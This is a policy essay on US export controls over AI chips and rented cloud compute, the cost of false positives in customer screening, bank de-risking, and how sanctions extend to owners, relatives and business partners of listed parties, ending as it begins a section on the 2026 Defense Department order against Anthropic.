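In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule covering foreign customers of American providers, including those who bought through foreign resellers. Besides collecting the names, payment details and beneficial owners that Allison and Triolo described, providers would have had to record email and IP addresses and certify their checks to Commerce every year. They would have had 15 days to report a deal that could let a foreign customer train a large model useful for cyberattacks. The Secretary of Commerce could have applied the "special measures" against accounts to a whole country or to a named foreign person.

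That last power closely resembles one the Treasury has had over banks since 2001. In 2014 the Treasury used it to propose barring American banks from holding accounts for FBME, a bank with a Tanzanian charter that did most of its business in Cyprus. The Treasury published its finding and invited comments, which is more than a company gets before BIS puts it on the Entity List. A federal judge in Washington still blocked the ban in August 2015, a day before it would have started. He thought the Treasury had probably disclosed too little of its unclassified evidence and had not properly considered a milder measure. The Treasury repeated the process and won in 2017, but by then Cyprus had revoked the licence of FBME's branch there.

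Commerce took comments on its cloud proposal until the end of April 2024 but had not issued a final rule when President Biden left office in January 2025. On his first day back, President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, which was the basis for the reports on training runs. He left in place the order behind the proposed identity checks, which he had signed in January 2021. The proposal appears to have stalled. The checks that now apply to cloud customers came through export control law instead, as conditions on the chips.

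### The January 2026 conditions

The January 2026 rule opened a route for selling chips such as Nvidia's H200 to buyers in China and Macau. Officials now consider these applications case by case, instead of presuming refusal as they did before. In return, the exporter has to vouch for people it may never have met. Its application to the Bureau of Industry and Security must include a description of the buyer's customer checks. If the buyer will rent out the chips, the exporter must also list any intended remote users from eight places: China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. A user counts if it is located in one of them or if its ultimate parent has its headquarters there.

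The rule does not require anyone to tell those users that US officials have received their names. If officials object to one user, they can refuse the whole application, and the exporter's easiest way to save the sale is to reapply without that user. The user would learn only that the data centre no longer had room.

The conditions still apply after training. A renter that trains a model on these chips may not pass the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) to any end user not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS authorises it. A start-up that finds a new client for its model would therefore need help from its cloud provider, and probably from the provider's chip supplier too.

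BIS expects the rule to add about 100 applications a year and estimates that each form will take the applicant roughly half an hour. Nobody estimated how many lawful remote users the checks would turn away, and the law did not require an estimate. Congress lets BIS issue such rules without prior notice and comment, which also removes the duty to analyse their effect on small businesses.

Even the private firms that help with enforcement have little protection. An independent American laboratory must test each shipment. BIS can withdraw a laboratory's approval "at any time and for any reason", for example by writing to an exporter. Every exporter using that laboratory then loses the case-by-case review until it finds another.

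### The November 2026 rule

For most of the history of cloud computing, renting out a server did not count as an export. BIS took this position in a January 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Chinese companies could therefore lawfully rent chips in places like Malaysia, and this had grown into a large business. Mercer (2026), in *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad*, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that by the end of 2026 China could have remote access to computing equal to about a million Nvidia H100 chips, with a range of 680,000 to 1.46 million.

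The rule of 19 November 2026 narrowed this route by adding section 744.24 to the export regulations. Its licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows about the data centre's customers, and it covers companies that have their own headquarters, or their ultimate parent's, in China, Macau or another embargoed country. An H200 scores a little under 16,000 of the rule's units of processing performance, so about 760 of them reach the threshold of 12 million. In three months at ordinary efficiency, that many chips could do perhaps a tenth of the computation that outside researchers estimate went into training GPT-4. The threshold is therefore well below what a leading laboratory uses, but far above what most businesses rent.

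The threshold is harder to apply than it looks, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Data centres that share work as a single system count together, even in different cities. A licence may also become necessary later if a data centre that bought its chips for other customers starts serving covered ones, even if the current owner had no part in the original purchase. The firm suggests that operators consider separating the compute they rent to covered customers from the rest, and it lists the threshold and how the total is calculated as subjects for public comment. If the total includes all covered customers together, a provider close to 12 million units has a reason to refuse the next Chinese customer, however small.

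Since 2023 a supplier has needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a company with its headquarters in China, wherever that company operates. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed this in May 2026, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026). The November rule applies the same headquarters test to rented computing, and providers must now do what BIS calls "robust due diligence", including on indirect ownership and control. Some customers will be hard to classify, such as Manus, an AI company that began in China with Chinese founders and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. A provider that wrongly accepted such a customer would have to explain itself to BIS.

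A data centre that was already serving covered companies above the threshold must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Officials have up to 90 days to resolve an ordinary application, not counting time spent waiting for more information, so a provider that applied in December might still have no answer in February. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also contains "significant but contestable" claims about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were legal. A provider that relied on the 2009 opinion may therefore worry about its past service as well as future restrictions, and dropping the customer is the simplest way to avoid adding to any violations.

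Commerce issued the 132-page rule without prior notice and comment, as Johnson reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The public can comment until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect and four weeks before the grace period ends. Providers can use that time to argue for a higher threshold or a clearer definition. Customers can comment too, but on the rule rather than on a provider's decision about them, and the provider would have made that decision long before BIS replied.

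The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because Commerce thinks smugglers are more likely to divert chips there. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). A Brazilian cloud company and an American one could therefore build next to each other in São Paulo under different rules, regardless of their conduct.

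| | January 2024 proposal | January 2026 rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Never final under Biden, apparently stalled since | In force | In force, open for comment until 19 January 2027 |
| Customers it concerns | All foreign customers of American providers | Remote users of chips sold to China and Macau | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in an embargoed country or Macau |
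| Size threshold | None for identity checks | None | 12 million units |
| Who deals with the government | The provider | The exporter | The exporter, or the data centre if its customers change |
| What the customer can do | Supply documents | Supply documents | Supply documents |

### A wrong yes and a wrong no

In an invented example, a data centre near Kuala Lumpur has been renting 800 H200 chips since the spring to a Chinese company that makes mapping software, and this rental exceeds the threshold under the new rule. The operator can apply for a licence and wait, cut the customer to 750 chips to bring the total just below 12 million units, or end the contract. The operator alone decides, though the outcomes are very different for the customer. Even if the customer is willing to show Washington everything it does, it can't make the operator apply.

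The operator has good reasons to be cautious. Under the export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a supplier has deliberately avoided the facts. BIS has long published a list of "red flags", such as a customer with little business background or one who is reluctant to say what the goods are for. The supplier makes the inquiries and judges the answers itself, and if doubts remain, it should drop the deal or put the matter to BIS.

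A company that supplies the wrong customer faces a civil penalty of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS doesn't have to prove intent to impose this penalty. A wilful violation is a crime that carries up to 20 years in prison. BIS could also put a foreign operator on the Entity List.

The export regulations carry no penalty for refusing a lawful customer. The customer can turn to its contract, but providers usually draft cloud contracts to allow for such refusals. Amazon's standard agreement, for example, lets the company terminate immediately to comply with the law or with government requests. American civil-rights law forbids providers to refuse a contract because of race or ancestry. A customer with a Chinese name and an office in Ohio might have a case, but it would have to prove that it would otherwise have got the contract,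 and the provider can usually cite some gap in the paperwork as its reason for refusing.

The 2024 proposal would have protected providers even more, because it was based on an emergency-powers act that protects from liability anyone who relies on it in good faith. Congress presumably wanted banks to be able to freeze money quickly without fear of lawsuits, which is reasonable. But the act also protects a bank that refuses a customer carelessly, as long as it does so honestly.

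### Why most flags can be wrong

The incentive to refuse matters more because providers can't reliably tell evaders from other customers, partly for arithmetic reasons.

Suppose, in another invented example, that 100 of a cloud provider's 100,000 customers are fronts for companies that the rules exclude. The provider's automated check, which is better than most real ones, catches 99% of the fronts and wrongly flags 1% of innocent customers.

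| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaders | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Innocent customers | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

The check flags 1,098 customers, and 999 of them, about 91%, have done nothing wrong. This happens because evaders are so rare that 1% of the innocent customers is about ten times as many people as nearly all of the evaders. If 1,000 of the 100,000 customers were evaders, the same check would flag 990 of them and 990 innocent customers, so half the flags would be right.

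A flag is still useful, because it raises the chance that a customer is an evader from one in a thousand to about one in eleven. A sensible provider would look further, but whether it does depends on money. Suppose that serving an evader costs the provider $300,000. Keeping a flagged customer without a review then has an expected cost of about $27,000, and a provider that acts only on this calculation will drop every flagged customer who brings in less profit than that. Now suppose that a careful review costs $500 and is always accurate. Since about 91% of flagged customers would pass, the review pays for itself only if the customer brings in more than about $550 in profit. The provider would drop all the flagged customers below that threshold without a review, knowing that about ten in eleven of them are innocent.

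The same calculation explains why a customer who brings in $5 million gets a review, a phone call and the benefit of the doubt, even though a serious evader is much more likely to be a large customer than a small one.

A second check can help a lot if it uses new information. If a second test, equally accurate and independent of the first, checked the 1,098 flagged customers, it would still flag 98 evaders but only about 10 innocent customers. But running the same name through another database isn't an independent test, because both databases probably contain the same mistake. The customer is often the easiest source of new information, because they have the passport, the share register and the electricity bill.

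Similar checks have already gone wrong for American consumers. In 2011 a car dealer in Dublin, California, refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because his credit report carried an alert that his name matched one on the Treasury's sanctions list. The credit bureau TransUnion had compared only first and last names. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with the same kind of alert in their files. When the case reached the Supreme Court in 2021, Justice Clarence Thomas noted in dissent that TransUnion could not confirm that a single alert it had sold was accurate. The majority let only the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to businesses recover damages.

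Ramirez could sue because Congress requires credit bureaus to follow reasonable procedures for accuracy. That law protects individual consumers, so it would not help a company that a cloud provider had flagged.

Figures from banks show a similar pattern. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, surveyed 19 of its members about 2017. They had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports of suspicious activity, so 96% of the alerts led to no report. The group wants lighter rules, so it had a reason to publish the number, and an alert that a clerk dismisses in two minutes does little harm. But the number does show that a large bank needs many clerks to keep false alarms from affecting customers.

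The arithmetic is much less of a threat to customers above the threshold in the November rule, because few companies rent 760 advanced chips at once. A provider may have only a few dozen such customers and can examine each by hand, and a fair share of them may really fall under the rule. But if evaders respond in the obvious way, by splitting one large order among many small accounts, providers would have to screen small customers too, and would again be looking for a handful of evaders among 100,000 accounts.

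### What banks did to their customers

Regulators fined banks heavily after 2010. HSBC paid $1.9 billion in 2012 over money laundering and sanctions violations, and BNP Paribas paid almost $9 billion in 2014 over sanctions violations. Many banks responded with de-risking, which means dropping whole categories of customers they considered risky.

The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, surveyed banks in the counties along the Mexican border, where many businesses handle a lot of cash. In 2018 it estimated that 80% of these banks had closed accounts over money-laundering risk. About the same share limited or refused accounts for high-risk types of customers because they drew closer attention from bank examiners. The second finding bears more directly on compute because it concerns groups of customers, and the banks themselves cited examiners' scrutiny as the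 reason.

Money-transfer firms, which migrants use to send wages home, suffered more than most. In 2015 the World Bank surveyed governments, banks and 82 of these firms for the G20. Among the firms, 28% said they could no longer get banking services, as did 45% of their agents. The Government Accountability Office later interviewed 25 firms that served Haiti, Liberia, Nepal and Somalia. Several, including all four that served Somalia, had begun moving money outside the banks, and some physically transported cash. The account closures had therefore made it harder for the authorities to follow the money, which the rules were meant to help them do.

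Charities had similar problems. In 2017 the Charity & Security Network, an American advocacy group, published a survey of 305 randomly sampled US charities that worked abroad. Two-thirds had trouble with banks. The most common problem was delayed transfers, which 37% reported, while about 6% had lost an account. When transfers failed, 42% had carried cash, which is dangerous for a small charity in a war zone.

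In Britain, banks closed about 45,000 accounts over financial-crime concerns in 2016–17 and about 343,000 in 2021–22, according to the Financial Conduct Authority, the regulator.

None of these numbers measures how many accounts were closed by mistake. The British total includes accounts that criminals really did use to move stolen money, and fraud grew over the same years. The surveys rely on self-reports from banks, charities and transfer firms, and a firm that has lost its account is more likely to answer. No study here compared the closed accounts with what a proper investigation would have found. Banks' motives were also mixed. In 2023 the US Treasury concluded that profitability, which includes the cost of compliance, was the main factor in banks' decisions to de-risk. That finding still fits the worry about cloud providers, because the $550 calculation predicts that a bank will drop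 a customer that costs too much to check.

It is not yet clear whether cloud providers will treat customers as banks did, because no public count of refused cloud customers seems to exist and the November rule is less than three weeks old. A company renting hundreds of chips is worth far more to its provider than a corner shop is to its bank, so large customers should do better than the charities did. Small customers, especially those from unfamiliar countries or with complicated ownership, look much more like the money-transfer firms. If American providers drop them, they can rent from providers that ask fewer questions or use Chinese chips, and the United States would know less about them.

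### What governments did about it

Two recent responses deal with closed bank accounts, and both leave out a good part of the problem.

On 7 August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against what it called politicised or unlawful debanking. It told bank regulators to stop pressing banks to drop customers over the risk to the banks' reputations. It also told them to look for banks that had denied services because of a customer's politics, religion or lawful but disfavoured business, and to fine those banks where appropriate. The Small Business Administration was to have its lenders find such customers and offer them their accounts back. That December the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, reported preliminary findings that the nine largest had restricted services to some lawful industries, including oil and gas, firearms and tobacco.

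Whether the order protects a customer depends on the bank's motive. It does little for a Somali money-transfer firm that lost its account because checking it was expensive, or for a man wrongly flagged because of his name. A similar order for cloud providers would protect a customer whom a provider disliked, but not the 999 in the example, whom the provider doesn't dislike.

The British rule sets the procedure for closing a customer's account. For contracts made since 28 April 2026, a bank or payment firm must normally give at least 90 days' notice, up from two months. It must explain the decision in enough detail for the customer to understand it, and say how to complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free for consumers and small businesses. Ninety days would give a cloud customer enough time to finish most training runs, move the data and sign with another provider.

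The government made exceptions, including for accounts that the bank reasonably suspects are used in serious crime. Few people would want a bank to give a fraudster three months to empty an account. But customers suspected by mistake, who most need an explanation, may get neither an explanation nor notice. An American bank also may not tell a customer that it has reported them to the Treasury, and British law makes it an offence to tip off someone under investigation. The usual result is a letter that cites a "business decision".

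Export law has no general ban on telling customers why they were refused, so a cloud provider could normally say which document was missing or which shareholder caused the concern. It usually has no duty to explain, and its lawyers may prefer that it didn't. Whether the law should require an explanation, and who should hear a refused customer's complaint, are questions about remedies.

### Privacy

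Critics of customer checks worry first about who would be checked. The 2024 proposal concerned only foreign customers, but a provider can't know that a customer is American until it has checked, so Americans would probably have had to prove it. Many people, including journalists, people who run privacy tools, and dissidents hiding from their own governments, rent servers for a few dollars a month with a card and an email address. If a company kept copies of all their passports, thieves could steal them, and governments could get them by compelling or bribing its staff.

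Defenders reply that a high threshold removes most of this problem, and Egan and Heim wanted one for that reason. A dissident doesn't need 760 H200s to publish a newsletter. A provider already knows the name and bank of a customer that size, and how many chips it uses for how long. Heim, Fist and colleagues argued in 2024 that a provider can learn much about whether a customer is training a large model from the number of chips, the hours and the traffic between machines, without reading the customer's data.

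The reply works well for identifying large customers but less well for two parts of the November rule. The licence requirement doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. Somebody has to establish what the chips are used for to apply that exemption. Traffic patterns might distinguish recommendation from model training, but a cautious provider may want to look more closely or demand a signed description of the customer's product. The rule also covers "indirect" access, so a provider whose customer rents out computing capacity needs to know who the customer's own clients are. Through a chain of resellers, the checks can reach companies that never crossed any threshold.

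American constitutional law gives customers little protection. The Supreme Court upheld banks' reporting duties in 1974 and ruled in 1976 that depositors have no constitutional right to privacy in records their bank holds. But in 2018 it held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a phone's location history, even though the phone company holds the data. A year's log of everything a company has computed is perhaps more like a location history than a bank record, but the question is unsettled, and a foreign customer with no ties to the United States could not make the argument.

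More accurate checks also require more private data. A provider that collects only a name and a country will make the kind of mistake that TransUnion made with Ramirez. If it also collects share registers, passports and project descriptions, it will flag fewer innocent customers but hold far more data that could leak. A provider could avoid some of this by asking for the extra documents only after a flag. In the example, 1,098 customers would then hand over documents instead of 100,000, and the provider could delete the documents once it had cleared each customer. That would work only if the provider asked before closing the account, and it has no reason to do so for customers worth less than $550.

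## When do penalties spread from a listed party to its associates?

A cloud provider that asks a customer for its share register still has to decide which shareholders are a problem. The Pittsburgh start-up lost its compute because an investor shared a name with somebody on a government list. If the match had been real and the investor had owned 8% of the company, whether the start-up should have lost its compute would depend on how far a penalty extends beyond the listed party.

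Governments extend penalties from a listed party to its associates on four grounds. Ownership covers companies in which the listed party holds shares. Control covers companies it has the power to run, whoever holds the shares. Association covers its relatives, friends and business partners. Dealing covers people who sell to the listed party or help it, and is the only ground that always involves something the associate did.

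### Counting shares

The US Treasury keeps a list of "Specially Designated Nationals" (SDNs), whose property American banks and companies must freeze. Its 50 per cent rule extends the freeze to any company in which listed parties own half the shares or more, even if the company itself is not on the list. Until August 2014 the Treasury considered each listed owner's stake separately. Since then it has added their stakes together, and the law firm Morgan Lewis (2014) called the companies covered in this way "shadow" SDNs.

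In a hypothetical example, two listed firms own 30% and 25% of company X. The rule covers X because their combined stake is 55%, even if the two firms are rivals who vote against each other. X owns 50% of company Y. Because the rule covers X, X's entire stake in Y counts, so the rule covers Y too, although the two firms' combined economic share in Y is only 27.5% (55% of 50%).

| Company | Owners | Listed firms' economic share | Covered? |
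|---|---|---|---|
| X | Listed firms, 30% and 25% | 55% | Yes |
| Y | X, 50% | 27.5% | Yes |
| Z | Y, 50% | 13.75% | Yes |
| V | One listed firm, 49% | 49% | No |
| W | V, 100% | 49% | No |

The listed firm's economic share in W is almost twice the two firms' share in Y, but the rule covers Y and not W because it is based more on control than on economic share. Owners with 55% of X can outvote everyone else if they act together, and can then decide how X votes in Y. This reasoning is weaker at exactly 50%, because a half-owner can usually block a decision but can't force one through.

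### The Affiliates Rule

Until September 2025, an Entity List listing covered the named company and its branches in the same country, but not subsidiaries that were separate legal persons, so a listed firm could set up a new company and keep buying. On 29 September 2025 BIS adopted the Treasury's test with immediate effect. Its Affiliates Rule, published in the Federal Register (2025) a day later, extended the licence requirement to any non-American company in which listed parties owned at least half the shares, directly or through other companies.

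BIS gave an example of a company with two listed owners. One owns 35% and faces a presumption of denial, and the other owns 15% and gets a case-by-case review. The company faces the presumption of denial too, and would even if the stakes were reversed. By that logic, an owner with 1% could determine which restrictions apply to a company whose other listed owner holds 49%.

Suppliers had to work out who owned their customers. Liability was strict, so a supplier that shipped to a covered affiliate broke the rule even if it didn't know who owned the affiliate, though ignorance could reduce the penalty. A supplier that knew of a listed shareholder but not the size of its stake had to find out, find an exception or apply for a licence. BIS also told suppliers to take extra care if a listed company held a significant minority stake in the customer or shared directors with it.

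An affiliate could ask the End-User Review Committee to exclude it by changing its owner's entry on the list. The committee had to approve the change unanimously, as with a removal from the list. BIS expected about 35 such requests a year and about 260 extra licence applications. Neither figure includes the customers whom suppliers would drop without applying for a licence.

BIS did not extend the rule to affiliates of companies under denial orders, which bar named parties from receiving American exports. It explained that a separate "related persons" procedure already gives those affiliates notice and a chance to respond. BIS can therefore warn associates before extending a penalty to them, but affiliates of companies on the Entity List could only request exclusion afterwards.

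The rule was in force for six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it on 10 November 2025 during trade negotiations with China, and the notice in the Federal Register (2025) provided for the restrictions to return automatically a year later. On 9 November 2026 BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. The same day China announced that it would keep its own export controls on 16 American entities suspended for another two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). As of early December 2026, a separate subsidiary of a listed company is not on the Entity List unless BIS has named it, as it named Apex. That will change in January unless BIS acts again. BIS did not consider the public comments on the rule when it suspended the rule or when it extended the suspension, and the timing of both decisions had more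 to do with trade talks than with the affiliates' conduct.

### A presumption instead of a number

The EU also freezes the assets of unlisted companies controlled by listed people, but it lets the companies contest that control. In December 2020 it listed a Belarusian man, and the next day two Lithuanian banks froze the accounts of EM System, a Lithuanian company in which he held shares. In March 2026 the EU's top court ruled that a 50% shareholding creates a presumption of control (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-84/24*, 2026). The company can try to rebut the presumption, and national governments must provide a procedure for this (Maltese Sanctions Monitoring Board, *Assets of non-listed companies may be frozen if controlled by sanctioned persons*).

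The Court of Justice of the European Union still reads "ownership" and "control" broadly, partly to preserve the element of surprise (Agence Europe, *Assets of a company not sanctioned by EU can be frozen*). In May 2026 it accepted the freezing of assets held through a trust (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Freezing of assets in trust*, 2026), which closes one obvious way around a test based on shares.

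Under the Treasury's rule, a company can't escape sanctions by proving that its listed half-owner has no say in the business, but it can escape if the owner sells. In January 2019 the Treasury lifted sanctions on the aluminium producer Rusal and its parent company, which it had listed because of the Russian billionaire Oleg Deripaska. He had cut his stake in the parent from about 70% to under 45%, and the companies had accepted new limits on his influence. The companies didn't have to disprove an accusation, but they needed Deripaska's cooperation, and a start-up may have little power to make an unwilling investor sell.

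### Headquarters as a kind of association

Some AI controls don't depend on a listed party. The headquarters test in the November 2026 rule on rented compute can restrict a subsidiary because of where its parent is based, and officials don't have to find that either company did anything.

The headquarters test and the Affiliates Rule cover different companies. Company X in Singapore has two listed shareholders that together own 55% of it, but neither has a majority, so X may have no parent company in China. If so, the headquarters test would not cover X. If an unlisted Chinese games company wholly owned a laboratory in Toronto, the headquarters test would cover the laboratory, but the Affiliates Rule would not.

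American constitutional law offers little protection against a test of this kind. In 1915 the Supreme Court ruled that Denver property owners had no right to individual hearings before the state raised all their valuations by 40%. In 1908 it had ruled that landowners in the same city were entitled to a hearing on how much each should pay towards paving a street. The usual reading is that a general policy needs no hearing, but a decision that depends on facts about a particular party may need one. On that reading, a company could not demand a hearing on whether Chinese-owned firms should lose access to compute, but it might be able to demand one on whether its parent is in Shanghai, provided it has enough American connections to claim due process.

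A headquarters test gives suppliers some certainty, because a company's address is easier to find than its chain of shareholders. But it burdens companies that have no military ties and cannot earn an exemption through good conduct.

### Relatives and friends

Courts have had more trouble with personal ties, which, unlike ownership, can't be measured in percentages. Nabil Sayadi and Patricia Vinck, a married couple in Belgium, ran the European branch of an American Muslim charity that the UN put on its Al-Qaida list in 2002. Weeks after opening a criminal investigation, Belgium gave the couple's names to the UN committee, which listed them in January 2003. The investigation ended in 2005 without a trial. Belgium asked the committee to remove them, but removal then required every member's agreement, and they stayed on the list.

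In 2008 the UN Human Rights Committee, a panel of experts that hears complaints under a treaty on civil rights, ruled in the case of a couple whose names Belgium had proposed for a UN sanctions list. It found that Belgium had violated their freedom of movement and their right to protection of their reputation. The panel could not review the UN list itself, so it judged Belgium's role in the listing. It faulted Belgium for proposing the names before the investigation had established anything, but it did not define how close a link to a listed party must be to justify a listing. The UN delisted the couple in 2009, and a year later the panel was still urging Belgium to consider compensating them.

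The EU's courts first set a real limit on sanctioning people for their family ties in the case of Pye Phyo Tay Za. He was a teenager in 2003 when the EU listed him as the son of a businessman close to Burma's military rulers. He told the court that he held no shares in his father's company when he was listed or when he sued, Courthouse News reported. In March 2012 the Court of Justice of the European Union annulled his asset freeze in *Arrêt dans l'affaire C-376/10 P* (2012). According to a summary by the London barristers' chambers Brick Court, sanctions against a country could reach its leaders and people with an obvious connection to them, but the Council of the EU could not list a businessman's relatives automatically. The judges doubted that there was even an indirect link between the regime's abuses and relatives whose own conduct "has not been criticised", in a passage quoted in Chambers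 and Partners' *Sanctions 2025* (2025).

Violetta Prigozhina, the mother of Wagner mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin, won on similar grounds in March 2023. The Council had described her as the owner of a company her son had founded and of other companies linked to him (Mondaq, *EU General Court annuls the listing*). But the judges found that family was the only proven link between them when the Council listed her (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-212/22*, 2023). She remained under sanctions because, as with Fridman and Aven, the Council had already renewed her listing (South China Morning Post, *Wagner mercenary chief’s mother wins rare appeal against Ukraine sanctions*). Later that year, the same court ruled for a Russian businessman's son because the Council had no evidence of "economic or capital ties" or common interests between father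 and son when it relisted the son (EU Law Analysis, 2023).

The limit has since become easier for the Council to meet. Elena Timchenko, who took part in her husband's foundation, lost her challenge in August 2025 because common interests beyond family ties are enough to justify a listing, even without business ties (WorldECR (2025)). Some of the Council's criteria also cover relatives explicitly. One applies to close relatives who benefit from a listed person. The Council must prove the family tie and a more than negligible advantage, but need not prove that anyone was evading sanctions (Export Compliance Daily's *EU Court Upholds Close Family Member Sanctions Listing Criteria* (2024)). The Syrian criteria named two whole families. Ammar Sharif, a brother-in-law of a member of one of them, had to produce evidence to rebut the presumption that he was connected to the regime, and he failed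 (Global Sanctions' *CJEU rejects Ammar Sharif’s sanctions delisting appeal* (2026)).

Britain requires less to sanction an associate. REDRESS's *UK Supreme Court Rules on Sanctions Proportionality* (2025) describes Eugene Shvidler, a British citizen, as a long-time associate of the Russian billionaire Roman Abramovich. The government froze Shvidler's assets worldwide in March 2022, and the UK Supreme Court upheld the freeze by four votes to one in *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025). The majority required only that the freeze make some plausible contribution to the pressure on Russia. They found this in the signal it would send to Shvidler and to others with friends in the Russian elite, and they gave ministers wide freedom because the aim was so important. They acknowledged in their opening paragraph that the people ministers can sanction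 are not accused of any wrongdoing.

Lord Leggatt, who dissented, saw no rational connection between freezing Shvidler's money and changing Russian policy. He called the freeze "oppressive, unjust and disproportionate", since Shvidler needed the government's permission even to buy food. He also thought judges were giving up their responsibility by deferring to ministers on whether the freeze was fair. His objection seems strong where the freeze is meant to send a message to other people, because a government could claim that purpose for freezing the money of almost any friend of almost any target.

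In another invented example, a woman runs a translation start-up in Dublin. Her father, who chairs a listed Chinese chip company, lent her €200,000 to start it. She has no shares or role in his company.

| Ruling | Link required | Would it allow her to be listed? |
|---|---|---|
| Sayadi and Vinck, 2008 | None defined, but a state should not propose a name before its investigation supports it | Not on suspicion alone |
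| Tay Za, 2012 | Her own obvious connection to the people the sanctions target | Probably not |
| Prigozhina, 2023 | Something beyond family, true on the day of listing | Perhaps, if she still owes him the money |
| Shvidler, 2025 | A plausible contribution to the aim of the sanctions | Perhaps, if officials say that it would put pressure on her father |

If the criteria covered relatives who benefit, the loan would probably be enough to list her. Most of these cases concern people who lost access to all their money, so courts may accept an even weaker link when someone loses access only to chips or compute.

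### Dealing with a listed party

Sanctions also reach people who do business with a listed party. The UK Supreme Court noted that friends and colleagues of a person whose assets Britain has frozen risk committing a crime if they engage with that person in a wide range of ways. Many American sanctions programmes let the Treasury list foreigners who give material support to a listed party. In 2026 the US government tried to make military contractors boycott Anthropic.

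A company accused of dealing with a listed party can at least dispute facts, such as whether a sale took place and what the seller knew. In July 2025 the chip-design software company Cadence admitted to 61 export violations and pleaded guilty to a criminal charge, with penalties and forfeitures of $140 million, according to Miller & Chevalier. It had sold to Central South CAD Center, an alias for China's National University of Defense Technology, which is on the Entity List. BIS alleged that Cadence had "reason to know" this. BIS also objected that Cadence exported to an associated entity after its own lawyers had spotted the warning signs and worked to drop the first customer.

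Suppliers such as cloud providers can avoid deciding whether a listed party's penalties extend to an associate by refusing anyone who resembles one. The penalties then spread further than the law requires.

### Start-ups, universities and joint ventures

The strongest reason for broad rules is that a listed firm can register a new company faster than BIS can add it to the list. BIS also argued that exporters would find a fixed ownership percentage fairly easy to apply because many already check ownership to comply with Treasury rules, and they can buy ownership data from commercial databases. It conceded that the official screening list would no longer show every restricted company and that ownership data are poor in some countries.

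The argument about evasion applies most strongly to start-ups, because front companies are also new, small and privately owned, but the argument about certainty is weakest for them. Suppose a venture fund owns 40% of a start-up, a listed company owns another 10%, and a second listed company owns 55% of the fund. The fund's stake counts in full, so the total is 50% and the Affiliates Rule, if it returns, would cover the start-up, although the listed firms' economic share is 32%. The start-up's share register would show the fund but not the fund's investors, whose identities are usually confidential. The founders might learn of the problem only when a chip supplier turned them down.

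They could solve this by selling one new share to an outsider, which would bring the total just below 50%. An evader could do the same, so the threshold protects a government less than it appears to. A careful supplier might still refuse, since a large listed minority owner is a warning sign. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) pointed out that exporters "can always apply for a license", but a supplier has little reason to do that for a small customer.

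Most universities have no shareholders, so the 50% test matters only for companies that a listed university owns, such as spin-offs. The Cadence case doesn't support a wider rule, because an alias is the listed university itself under another name, which the old rules already covered. Universities are more exposed to tests of association, because their researchers write papers and run trials with people at hundreds of other institutions. The University of Michigan's study in the WuXi case is an example. The argument about shell companies is also weak here, because nobody can quickly set up a working university to buy chips. A rule based on research ties would therefore cover many innocent institutions and catch few evaders. A rule about what a laboratory does with particular chips would fit the risk better, though it would be harder to enforce.

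Joint ventures often have two equal owners, so a listed partner's stake of exactly 50% can restrict a business that an unlisted partner half owns. BIS recognized this and allowed 60 days of continued trade with joint ventures whose other partner was from the United States or certain friendly countries, but not with those whose partner was from elsewhere. Giving those partners the same 60 days would have sacrificed little surprise, because a joint venture with a well-known partner can hardly disappear overnight, and the partner could have used the time to buy out the listed company.

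An ownership percentage is also a poor guide to who runs a joint venture. A listed firm with 49% may appoint the chief executive and supply all the engineers, while one with 50% may be a passive investor. The EU's presumption handles the passive investor better, because the venture can prove who makes the decisions. But it can do so only after the restriction has taken effect, and if it needs chips to finish a training run, it may not be able to wait for a ruling.

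## What happens when the government cuts off an AI developer or its models?

On 27 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered every company that does business with the US military to stop all commercial activity with Anthropic. Read literally, the order would have forced a caterer that served one army base and subscribed to Claude to give up either the contract or the subscription. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed the order. The Defense Department, also called the Department of War, separately excluded Claude from its own computer systems. Within a month of each other, two courts reached opposite conclusions about whether Anthropic had received a fair hearing.

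### The contract

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) details what happened next, most of which is undisputed. The Department granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The Department used a special version of the model, Claude Gov, whose usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the Department used the model and had no technical means of enforcing these limits, which existed only in the contract.

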